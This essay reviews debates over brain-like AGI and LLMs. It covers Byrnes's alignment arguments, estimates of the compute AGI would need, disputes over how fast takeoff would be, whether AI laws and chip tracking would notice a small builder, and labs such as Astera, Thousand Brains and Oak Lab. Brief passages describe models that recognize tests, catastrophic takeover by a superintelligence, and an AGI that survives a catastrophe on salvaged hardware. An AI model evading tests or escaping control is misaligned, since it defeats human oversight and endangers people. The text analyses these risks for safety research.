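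The range of acceptable values for an AGI may also be wider than it seems. Byrnes doesn't think an AGI needs perfect values. It could want to give people time for a long, careful discussion of humanity's future and then accept whatever they decide.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes that the two kinds of AI are so different. He expects human feedback, interpretability and methods for controlling untrusted AIs to carry over from LLMs to agents like MuZero. He also thinks developers would probably use LLMs as components of such agents, and would have weaker versions to practise on before building a full AGI. Such a hybrid offers the best hope of keeping today's safety research useful, provided that its human-like part, the LLM, helps determine its goals and doesn't just supply knowledge.

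| | LLMs in 2026 | Brain-like AGI, as Byrnes expects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of goals** | Mostly human text, which developers then adjust with feedback and RLVR | A reward function that programmers write, and experience |
| **Testing before release** | Developers can test the model they release, but it may recognize the test | Tests cover only a snapshot of a system that keeps learning |
| **Goal stability under learning** | Parameters normally stay fixed in use, though further training can change character | Goals keep moving towards the reward function, for better or worse |
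| **Use of AI to supervise AI** | Already practical, with doubts about the supervisors | Needs a trustworthy AGI first, and the work could change its goals |

Given what is known now, LLMs are easier to align in every row of the table. Brain-like AGI would have the advantage only if somebody discovered what to write in the reward function, because its tendency to keep moving towards what that function rewards would then be a strength.

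Byrnes still doesn't recommend trying to reach AGI through LLMs. He doubts it would work, because of how they learn. If it did, he thinks the resulting AGIs would soon invent brain-like AGI, which he considers more dangerous, unless they were wiser and better at cooperating than people. He also expects that developers could reach AGI this way only by using far more reinforcement learning and letting the models learn continuously, which would remove what has kept LLMs safe. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives some support to his worry about reinforcement learning. It isn't yet much of a test of continuous learning, because the models in those studies had fixed parameters while they worked.

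## Compute needs, speed of takeoff and what regulators could see, 2020 to 2026

Governments would know where to look for the first brain-like AGI if it needed one of the world's largest data centres, but if it needed only a gaming computer, they might not hear of it until its builders told them. Estimates of the computing power required start from the brain, the only thing known to have human-level general intelligence.

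### Counting the brain's operations

Researchers usually count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) summarizes an investigation for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy into how many FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. Carlsmith compares the project to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough to build a bridge, but a better design might use fewer.

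The method he trusts most counts the signals between cells. A spike that reaches a synapse is one signal, and the brain has about this many per second:

$$(10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15}\text{ synapses}) \times (0.1\text{ to }1\text{ spikes per second}) = 10^{13}\text{ to }10^{15}$$

He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Computing when each of the 10¹¹ neurons should fire fits in the same range. He guesses that learning and the brain's slower chemical signals wouldn't add much.

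Another method scales up from a part of the brain that computers can imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does the equivalent of 10⁹ calculations per second. The whole brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as large, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons or another measure, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵. But recent neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain.

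A third method starts from the brain's energy use. Erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain's 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second. This limits the brain's FLOP per second only if each FLOP erases at least one bit. Carlsmith also looked briefly at how much information the brain moves around.

He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He stressed that the science was far from settled.

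### The case for one gaming GPU

Byrnes gave a lower estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He thinks the evidence favours the bottom of the ranges for synapses and firing rates, and that one FLOP per signal is plenty. His estimate is therefore at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics processor (GPU), is rated at 8.3 × 10¹³.

He considers even this too high, because programmers would write the brain's learning algorithm directly instead of simulating the neurons that carry it out. He illustrates this with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that imitated its circuits perfectly needed a computer about 1,000 times as fast, but rougher imitations played the same games on ordinary computers in the 1990s. He would lower the estimate by another factor of perhaps 100 for this reason, though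 he admits he doesn't justify the number.

Byrnes gave a 75 percent chance that one gaming computer from January 2023 could run an AGI that thought at human speed and was as good at science as John von Neumann. His estimate was for an AGI about three years after people had widely learned how to build one, so it doesn't measure the computing power the first AGI would need.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and brain efficiency, objected in the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that a GPU reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers. Brain activity is sparse, with most neurons silent at any moment. Cannell expected training to take about 1,000 GPUs, mainly for their memory. Byrnes had argued that an adult brain stores no more than 10 gigabytes, but raised the limit to 100 in 2024 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who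 had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. Byrnes kept his headline estimate, but at the new limit the AGI would need either slower memory or several RTX 4090 cards, which have 24 gigabytes of memory each.

### The price of a lifetime's learning

To train an AGI from scratch, its makers would also have to pay for its education. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so at Carlsmith's central rate a human education would take

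$$10^{15} \text{ FLOP per second} \times 10^{9} \text{ seconds} = 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

The same calculation for the RTX 4090 gives 8.3 × 10²² FLOP. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that brain-like AGI will need 1,000 times less training compute than developers were using for LLMs in 2022. He is referring to GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so his figure is about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ryan Greenblatt estimated in a comment that a human lifetime of computation is roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP and that a training run of that size cost about $200,000 in 2025. The other prices below use his rate.

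| Basis of the estimate | Training FLOP | How many times less than GPT-4 | Price of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's central rate for 10⁹ seconds | 10²⁴ | 20 | $670,000 |
| Greenblatt's figure for a human lifetime | 3 × 10²³ | 70 | $200,000 |
| One RTX 4090 for 10⁹ seconds | 8.3 × 10²² | 240 | $55,000 |
| Byrnes's "1000× less" | 2 × 10²² | 1,000 | $13,000 |

So the usual brain estimate is 50 times too high to support Byrnes's claim. An estimate based on the gaming GPU, which would take about seven and a half years to perform 2 × 10²² FLOP, is four times too high. That gap disappears if the AGI needs only eight years of experience, or if it uses a quarter of the card's speed for 32 years. But Byrnes also says that training on one such card might take "many months", which implies a total nearer 10²¹ FLOP. His numbers are rough guesses and don't fit together exactly.

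All of them are tiny by current standards. Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, but the research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 in 2025. The largest runs had been growing four- or fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs of 2026 would use around 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 2,000 times as much as the 10²⁴ run and 100,000 times as much as Byrnes's.

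The prices cover one successful run and none of the failures before it. They also depend on a lifetime being the right comparison. Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of learning algorithms, asked why evolution's learning shouldn't count too. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts for Open Philanthropy drew on Carlsmith's work, had put evolution's total at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Greenblatt gave both comparisons some weight, but less to evolution because it is so wasteful. If the cortex learns from scratch, most of evolution's work went into finding the algorithm, which neuroscientists may be able to copy.

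### Thirty person-years or several million

Byrnes expects training to take little compute and takeoff to be very fast. He thinks that once brain-like AI does anything that seems impressive and on the way to AGI, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of research in two years. If no further research is needed, a single training run would go from the first impressive results to superintelligence, perhaps within a week.

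His main reason is that he believes intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found yet. People invented farming, computers and rockets all with the same brain design, which evolution barely changed after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

He also thinks most of the work comes before the first impressive result, because a brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, without a head start from imitating people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go this way, by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, but little more to go far beyond it. A brain-like AI that reached human-level understanding could likewise go further by adding neurons, running faster or copying itself. If its builders got stuck, they could look for the missing tricks in 100,000 neuroscience papers.

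In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, superintelligence also arrives within months, but by a different route. Byrnes estimates that the scenario includes millions of person-years of research between the first impressive systems and superintelligence. AIs do nearly all of this research. At one point, 300,000 copies work at 50 times human speed, or 15 million person-years of thought per year.

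The two routes differ in a formula that Nick Bostrom proposed in *Superintelligence*:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort put into improving an AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. In *AI 2027*, improvement gets harder, but the effort grows even faster because AIs are improving AI. Byrnes expects improvement to be easy once someone has the right algorithm, so a small group could do it without the AI's help. Self-improvement might shorten the end of the process, but he thinks the AI would by then already be like a million very fast von Neumanns.

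### Why it might be slower

Greenblatt made the most detailed reply. He expects people to build a bad version of any new method before they build a good one, and to run it on far more hardware. The first useful brain-like AI might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime, or 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by his figure. It would already be better than people at some tasks, and developers could combine it with LLMs. He expects somebody with a much bigger cluster to have automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

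He doesn't think a simple core implies quick progress either. One could explain the core of a modern LLM in a 30-page guide, but researchers took years to get from the idea to today's models.

Go also took longer than Byrnes's analogy suggests, since programs spent many years between amateur level and world champion. Greenblatt estimated that AlphaZero improved by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase in compute. To go from a skilled player, 2 standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman one at 7.5, it would need 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general he expected only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase near the level of top humans. At that rate the same climb takes

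$$10^{5.5/1.2} \approx 38{,}000$$

times as much. A project that began with Byrnes's 2 × 10²² FLOP would end at about 8 × 10²⁶, more than Grok 4 used, unless better algorithms supplied part of the gain.

Greenblatt put the chance of the purest form of Byrnes's scenario at about 3 percent. In that form, a team with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips takes an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. Greenblatt expected takeoff to last from six months to a few years. He also treated the huge investment in AI as modest evidence for his view, because he would expect it if takeoff were gradual but not if it were sudden.

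Other commenters doubted that the core is simple. Wyeth wrote that reality has a surprising amount of detail, and that the genome's instructions are probably compressed and so harder to decipher than their length suggests. Byrnes replied that an AGI does not need many of those details, such as which muscles to contract to vomit.

Another commenter argued that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm might combine 20 separate inventions. In that case, an AI with half of them would be an expensive or mediocre AGI until researchers found the rest. Byrnes answered that such an AI wouldn't do anything that LLMs can't already do, so nobody would be impressed by it.

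Seth Herd, who helped develop the Leabra model, hoped brain-like systems would learn badly before they learned well, which would give their builders time to see the danger. Byrnes agreed that they would learn badly first, but thought this would happen in small demonstrations that few people notice. He also expected researchers to make the algorithm run efficiently at that stage.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as impressive. As LLMs improve, a new kind of AI has to do more before anyone pays attention to it, so the public may well get less warning. That doesn't make the remaining research easier. Byrnes gives good reasons to expect little warning, but his estimate of 30 person-years depends on a core that nobody has seen.

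LLMs may also do more of the research than he expects. In 2025 he compared their role in finding the core to that of a search engine. If they contribute much more, a large company is more likely to make the discovery, and it would have the hardware to run an inefficient first version.

### Would the law notice?

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. As a guide, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue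 above $500 million have the heaviest duties under the California law.

Byrnes's run of 2 × 10²² FLOP is below all three thresholds, and so is a billion seconds on a gaming GPU. The 10²⁴ run would exceed only the lowest, which brings duties such as documenting the model and summarizing its training data. Those duties might not apply, because the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone releases a brain-like AI. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, but it would have to know the model existed. Greenblatt's wasteful first version, at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would exceed all three thresholds.

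By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none had become law. A rule based on training compute would not cover Byrnes's run unless its threshold were 5,000 times lower than California's. A rule based on abilities could cover it, but officials would first have to find it. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so it would not cover a model that stays in the laboratory. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and Byrnes puts the whole takeoff at two years at most.

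Legislators could lower the thresholds, but a limit of 2 × 10²² FLOP would cover models much smaller than GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Regulators would then have to pick out one dangerous project from many ordinary ones.

### Tens of thousands of possible builders

Once the method is known, Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train a superintelligence. He assumes they would use about ten H100s, which could finish the training run he describes in about three weeks at full speed. He thinks knowing where the giant data centres are and what they run would help governments only slightly.

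He is also pessimistic about campaigns to pause AI. He worries most about researchers who test new algorithms on small problems and publish the results. Campaigners mostly criticize LLMs, and these researchers can sincerely agree and present their own work as the safer alternative. He doesn't expect governments to restrict such work. The United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but the algorithm spread anyway, and the restrictions turned out to be unconstitutional.

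Some people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, have argued that reaching AGI sooner would be safer because there would be fewer chips for it to run on. If Byrnes is right about how much compute AGI needs, it is already too late for that. Nvidia had reportedly sold 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, mostly to people with gaming computers.

An AGI that could run on cheap hardware might also depend less on people. Byrnes imagines one that survives a catastrophe with a chip, a solar panel and a couple of remote-controlled robots, and uses salvaged parts to build more. He points out that this would not work if each robot needed 10,000 GPUs to control it. A commenter thought the AGI would fail within weeks as the electricity grid collapsed, but conceded after an exchange about solar panels that it could rebuild slowly.

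Chip tracking would do a lot against a group that needed 10,000 chips, though little against one with only ten. It is worth doing in case Greenblatt is right, and would be most useful early on, while the algorithm was still inefficient. Byrnes thinks a leading group could gain some time, though he expects months at best, by keeping its method secret and using its lead to run safety tests.

He says liability might help, but doesn't have a strong opinion. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This could make a large company more careful, but a small group couldn't pay for a catastrophe, and nobody could collect if the AI had taken over. He would also like governments to announce that companies can cooperate on safety without breaking competition law.

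Byrnes puts more hope in preparation. While brain-like AI still looks irrelevant, he wants researchers to work out how to give it safe motives and how to test it in isolation. This work would be useful whether takeoff is fast or slow, and it doesn't require a new law or a way to find the builders. But it would protect people only if whoever built the AGI knew about it and chose to use it.

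## Laboratories and companies copying the brain, 2022 to 2026

Some of the people most likely to build a brain-like AGI have announced that they are trying to, but none has succeeded. Byrnes's test is whether a system is an actor-critic agent that learns a world model and plans with it. In late 2026, the clearest candidates to pass this test were designs from the Astera Institute and a new company called Oak Lab. Several better-known projects copy only one feature of the brain.

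### Astera pays for both sides

In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, Astera's co-founder Jed McCaleb (2026) promised the institute's AGI division more than $1 billion over the next ten years. Dileep George joined from DeepMind to lead it. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, who developed Vicarious's letter-reading network with George, leads research on world models that represent things at several levels of abstraction, for planning far ahead. Astera (2025) had already committed more than $600 million to a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, who helped discover the face patches in monkeys. McCaleb wants the engineers to use her findings to develop algorithms, and their difficulties to be used in choosing new experiments.

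Astera's *Neuro-AI* lists the problems the engineers are working on, including how an agent keeps learning from experience, how it works out which actions earned a reward, and what the structure of the neocortex reveals about efficient learning. A system that solved these problems would fit the definition of brain-like AGI well. The division measures its progress on tasks that people still do much better than AI.

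McCaleb argues that nobody knows how to keep the goals of current AI aligned as circumstances change, and that principles from biology could produce systems "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". But in his announcement he treats reward as a problem of assigning credit to the right actions, and doesn't say what the AGI should find rewarding. Besides paying for this attempt to build brain-like AGI, Astera has since August 2022 funded safety research by Byrnes, who makes the main argument that such AGI would be catastrophic by default.

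The neuroscience programme, Astera Neuro, also aims to "understand and engineer consciousness", according to CCN's *Thank You to Our Sponsors* (2026), a page for a neuroscience conference. That goal will alarm anyone who worries that a brain-like AGI might suffer.

### How Monty recognizes a mug

Jeff Hawkins now believes that each of Mountcastle's columns learns complete models of objects by itself, and that thousands of columns combine their results. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes a platform for AI and robotics based on this theory. The project began at Numenta, which hoped that its software would need less energy and data than existing AI, as Nellis reported in *Numenta, backed by Gates Foundation, releases open-source AI model*. The software is called Monty, after Mountcastle.

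*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) explains how Monty works. A sensor module examines a small patch of an object and reduces it to a location, the direction the surface faces, and features such as colour. A learning module, Monty's counterpart of a column, stores and recognizes objects. A motor system moves the sensor. The modules all exchange messages in the same format, so engineers can add more without redesigning the rest.

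To learn a mug, Monty moves its sensor over the surface and stores what it detects at points in a reference frame, a coordinate system attached to the mug. Adding a point doesn't change the other stored objects, so learning a new object doesn't erase them.

To recognize an object, a learning module keeps a large set of hypotheses. Each one specifies an object, how the object is turned, where on it the sensor is, and a score for the evidence so far. When the sensor moves, the module updates the location in each hypothesis:

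$$x_t = x_{t-1} + R^{-1} v_t$$

Here $v_t$ is the movement of the sensor, and $R$ is the object's rotation under the hypothesis. Suppose the sensor starts on a smooth, curved wall. The wall could belong to a soup can, a mug with its handle on the right, or the same mug turned so its handle is on the left. Each hypothesis has a score of 1. The sensor then moves 5 centimetres to the right and detects a thin loop.

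For the first mug, the new location is on the handle, where the module has stored a thin loop, so the score rises to 2. For the turned mug, $R^{-1}$ changes 5 centimetres right into 5 centimetres left in the mug's own coordinates. That location is on the bare wall, so the score falls to 0. The can has no loop there either, so its score also falls to 0. Unlike a mismatch in shape, a mismatch in colour can't lower a score, because a mug can be any colour.

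Monty can also choose where to look. It lines up its two best candidates for the object and finds the point on the first that is farthest from the second. If the candidates are a mug and a can, and the mug's wall is always within half a centimetre of the can but its handle sticks out 4 centimetres, the sensor goes to the handle.

### Voting and test results

Several learning modules can share their hypotheses, which Hawkins's group calls voting. Suppose one module's leading hypothesis is that its sensor is on the rim of a mug, and a second module's sensor is 3 centimetres to the right and 4 centimetres lower. The first module adds this displacement to its own location, using its hypothesis about the mug's rotation, and obtains a point on the handle. It sends the point to the second module, which raises the scores of its own mug hypotheses near that point. If the first module has the wrong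 rotation, the point may be in empty space, where it raises no scores. The two modules' hypotheses therefore have to match on how the mug is placed, as well as on what the object is.

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty in a simulator on 77 household objects, which it had learned from 14 angles each:

| Condition | Objects identified | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Angles used in training | 98.6% | 0° |
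| Noise added to the sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New angles | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new angles | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new angles, and every object the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Guessing would give 1.3 percent. The score for blue objects is good evidence that Monty relies mainly on shape. Monty also needs little data. After eight views of each object, it identified 88 percent of them, though its estimates of their rotation were off by 46 degrees on average.

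Choosing where to look helped only slightly, raising accuracy from 95.6 to 96.4 percent and cutting the typical number of steps from 30 to 28. Voting made recognition much faster with little effect on accuracy. But the researchers stopped each test once any two modules had produced an answer, so some of the gain in speed probably came from having more modules that could finish early.

The conditions were also easy in other ways, because Monty sensed one object at a time, its sensor measured depth directly, and the researchers supplied each object's name and rotation during training. The Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the team had a working prototype in the physics simulator MuJoCo and had improved Monty's models of objects made of other objects.

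Monty is brain-like in structure, but it would fail Byrnes's test. It learns without reward, and Leadholm and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future research. This fits Hawkins's view that a neocortex alone is as harmless as a map. But Monty moves its sensor only because programmers gave it rules for exploring, such as following curved edges and testing its best guess, and an AGI would need far more general motives.

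### LeCun's innate costs

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has described such motives. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes an agent with a world model, an actor that plans with it, and a fixed "intrinsic cost" that works like pain, hunger and other drives. A critic learns to predict future cost. This design is close to Byrnes's picture of the brain. LeCun also suggested that an agent could have a drive to see joy in people nearby, which would motivate empathy.

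LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) describes world models that learn from cameras and other sensors. These models predict an abstract summary and leave out unpredictable details. A model of a windy street might predict where a cyclist will be but not how each leaf will move. A world model like this could be one component of a brain-like AGI, but whether AMI builds an AGI depends on whether it adds the drives and the critic.

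LeCun told Singapore's Economic Development Board that the technology would be "safer and, in a way, more controllable" than LLMs. He has argued elsewhere that if a system acts only by planning towards objectives, those objectives can include safety rules. Byrnes replied in 2023 that LeCun hadn't shown how to write drives that produce good behaviour. For instance, a drive to see joy in nearby people has the same flaw as sympathy on its own.

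### Learning from reward alone

David Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London (Fortune, 2026). *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written by Huang and Lin for Sequoia, an investor in the company, describes a "superlearner" that would discover everything from motor skills to scientific breakthroughs through its own experience, with "No pre-training. No imitation." Huang and Lin present it as a mind that is not a copy of ours, but Byrnes counts reinvented algorithms as brain-like, so Ineffable could build a brain-like AGI without drawing on neuroscience. The company has also chosen not to use imitation, which he thinks has kept LLMs decent. Silver outlined his approach to safety in his earlier essay with Richard Sutton, and Byrnes's objections to that approach would apply to Ineffable.

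Sutton has his own company. According to Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, he had been working with Keen Technologies, which the games programmer John Carmack founded with an initial $20 million. In slides for a talk, Keen listed six researchers and rejected LLMs because they "can know everything without learning anything". *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot built for Keen that works an Atari joystick while a camera films the screen. A real game doesn't pause while the program learns, so the robot tests whether an algorithm can learn in real time.

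In 2026 Sutton and Khurram Javed left to found Oak Lab. The lab is named after a design that Sutton presented at NeurIPS in *The Oak Architecture*. The design is a form of model-based reinforcement learning in which every component keeps learning and the agent invents its own intermediate goals. For example, an agent in a building might pick out doors as a useful feature, set itself the task of reaching one, and learn how to do it. It could then learn where that behaviour leads and use it as a single step in longer plans. This part of Oak addresses the gap in Byrnes's own model concerning long plans.

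Oak Lab's first published method concerns noise. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* explains that standard training spreads the blame for an error across all of a network's parameters, so the network also learns from coincidences. Sutton's older algorithm, IDBD, instead changes each connection by

$$\Delta w_i = \alpha_i \, \delta \, x_i$$

where $\delta$ is the error, $x_i$ is the input to that connection, and $\alpha_i$ is a learning rate for that connection alone. If one input predicts the outcome and 99 are random, the corrections for the useful input tend to agree with one another, and its learning rate rises. The corrections for the others point in no consistent direction, and their learning rates fall. The new version extends the idea to neural networks, and in the lab's tests it learned the real pattern when standard training was swamped by noise.

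According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, the company aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, the power the brain uses. The gaming card in Byrnes's compute estimate draws about 450 watts. Oak is the clearest example of a design that would pass Byrnes's test if it worked, and an agent using so little power would be very hard for regulators to notice. So far, the evidence for Oak consists of small experiments.

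### When only the efficiency is brain-like

The Singapore company Sapient advertised its hierarchical reasoning model (HRM) as brain-inspired because a slow module guides a fast one, much as some brain regions work on longer timescales than others. The network has only 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 examples. TechTalks' *New brain-inspired AI model shows a more efficient path to reasoning* (2025) reported that HRM had near-perfect scores on hard Sudokus and large mazes, and scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI, a test of inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

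ARC Prize, which runs the test, checked these claims in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32 percent on hidden puzzles, which is impressive for its size, and 2 percent on a harder version of the test. The researchers then replaced its two modules with an ordinary transformer, the type of network used in LLMs, with the same number of parameters. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM. A feature that lets the network revise its answer mattered much more, and one round of revision added 13 points. HRM could attempt only puzzles whose examples it had trained on.

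*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) confirms that each HRM module is a small transformer. Very little of HRM's performance therefore comes from anything taken from the brain, and HRM isn't an agent that pursues goals in the world. The idea may still lower the cost of pretraining. *HRM-Text* (2026) applies it to language and concludes that small laboratories and even individuals can now afford to pretrain competitive models.

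Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory with $180 million in seed funding, also aims for the brain's efficiency. In TechCrunch's *Flapping Airplanes on the future of AI*, its founders call their approach brain-inspired but not brain-constrained, and say they want models that learn from far less data than today's. Brains learn well from little data, but a method that achieves this needn't resemble theirs. The company would be building brain-like AI in Byrnes's sense only if it arrived at the brain's algorithms.

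### A cubic millimetre of mouse

Groups that do want to copy the cortex now have a much better map of part of it. In April 2025 the MICrONS project, a collaboration of more than 150 scientists with money from a US intelligence research agency, published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. The Allen Institute then cut the tissue into roughly 28,000 slices and photographed them with electron microscopes, and a team at Princeton used AI to trace the cells across the slices. The map contains about 200,000 cells, 523 million synapses and 4 kilometres of nerve fibre, and takes up 1.6 petabytes.

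A mouse brain is about 500 times as large, and a human brain about 1.2 million times. At the same level of detail, a human map would need

$$1.6 \times 10^{15} \times 1.2 \times 10^{6} \approx 2 \times 10^{21} \text{ bytes}$$

or two billion terabytes. Storage isn't the only obstacle, because the tracing programs make mistakes, and people had corrected the wiring of only a small fraction of the neurons by the time of publication.

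Because the team had both the activity and the wiring of the same neurons, it could test how the two relate. Neurons that responded to similar things were more likely to be connected, even when in different visual areas. This is a clue to how the cortex learns, but a map of dead tissue can't show how connections change with experience. MICrONS also covers none of the hypothalamus or brainstem, so it is more useful for building the learning part of an AGI than for finding the drives that make people kind.

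### The 2024 roadmap

In November 2024, Patrick Mineault and colleagues, including Adam Marblestone and Anthony Zador, published *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a long roadmap that covers seven ways neuroscience might help make AI safer. Three involve building models of the brain: "digital twins" that predict how the senses respond, virtual animals with simulated bodies, and simulations detailed down to the cell. The others are to design better cognitive architectures, train AI systems partly on brain recordings, work out the brain's loss functions (the quantities its learning reduces), and use neuroscientists' methods to interpret AI.

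Some evidence supports training networks on brain recordings. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition network partly to match activity in the visual cortex of mice, and it became harder to fool with noise and with images altered to mislead it. Such training could make an AGI's perception more reliable, but not its goals.

Working out the brain's loss functions is the work closest to Byrnes's programme, because it includes asking what the brain finds rewarding. Researchers can try to infer rewards from behaviour, but many rewards can explain the same behaviour, as with the maze agent. They would need to record from the reward circuits, most of which are in the deep structures that MICrONS left out.

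## Which kind of AGI comes first: forecasts and results, 2023 to 2026

Several of the groups copying the brain are betting that large language models won't reach AGI before they do. Byrnes makes the same bet, though he hopes those groups fail. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) he called himself an "LLM plateau-ist", meaning someone who thinks LLMs will stop improving before they can radically change the world. Some plateau-ists were unimpressed by the models of the time and expected data or computing power to run out. Byrnes had a theoretical reason for thinking LLMs were the wrong kind of system, but he wouldn't explain it in public, because if he was right the explanation might help somebody build AGI sooner.

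He made few testable predictions. He was fairly confident that AI wouldn't transform the world in 2023, thought it probably wouldn't in 2024, and was increasingly unsure about later years. He told a reader that his forecasting record was "basically nonexistent". He also denied that a plateau would make AI safe, and said he would worry slightly less if he thought LLMs could reach AGI.

### From "plateau" to "not ever"

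By June 2025 he was more categorical. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that LLMs will never scale to superintelligence, whatever developers add to them, "not soon, not ever". He conceded that he could be wrong, and again didn't argue for the claim. He guessed that the next kind of AI, which he expects to be brain-like, would arrive in 5 to 25 years, between 2030 and 2050. He didn't rule out 2030, because LLMs had gone from nothing to GPT-4 in five years, and a new method wouldn't have to wait for huge data centres. But he doubted that anyone would build such an AI sooner, given how much research remained.

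In a note added to the 2023 essay in June 2026, he stood by the essay but regretted the word "plateau", which he called "a poor choice born of sloppy thinking". He pointed out that each new version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the one before, yet no chess program is going to take over the world. LLMs might likewise keep getting better at some things while always remaining bad at others that matter.

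This statement of his view is clearer but harder to test, because a rising score on almost any test is now compatible with it. Byrnes admits he finds it tricky to turn the claim into predictions. He is confident that LLMs won't do all three of these things: wipe out humanity, invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonize the galaxy. He is less confident that they couldn't wipe out humanity.

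### Copying a player who is still learning

He has published one part of his reasoning in detail. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) begins with systems that keep learning, such as AlphaZero and the human brain. Each has a way of choosing what to do next and a rule that permanently changes its connections to improve its later choices. Such a system can start with nothing, become an expert, and discover strategies that nobody has shown it. Byrnes thinks that better notes or a longer context window (the text a model can take in at once) would solve a much smaller problem. No set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert, and GPT-2 would not become GPT-5 with a longer context window, however long.

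His example is a program that learns the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The program starts at random and improves over a million updates. In simplified form, each update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\delta_t\,\nabla_\theta Q_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t)$$

The program's parameters are $\theta$, and $Q$ is its estimate of the reward that will follow move $a$ when the screen shows $s$. The error in that estimate is $\delta$, the gradient $\nabla_\theta Q$ shows how each parameter affected the estimate, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change.

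A transformer like the ones in LLMs is trained on the whole process to predict the program's next move. Its developers then freeze its parameters and let it play by outputting the move it predicts is most likely. The transformer may be able to copy the program's play at a stage covered in its training. But to keep improving as the program would, it would have to reproduce the effect of repeatedly changing $\theta$ without changing its own parameters.

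An ideal imitator could do this by testing every possible computer program as an explanation of the moves, until it found the learning program itself. No real computer could run such a search, and training a transformer can only find the fixed network that comes closest. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a million updates produce is to carry them out, which means running the learning program rather than imitating it. Similarly, he thinks an LLM can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or after a month of studying a known branch of mathematics, but can't imitate his learning well enough to follow him through years of building a field that isn't in the training data.

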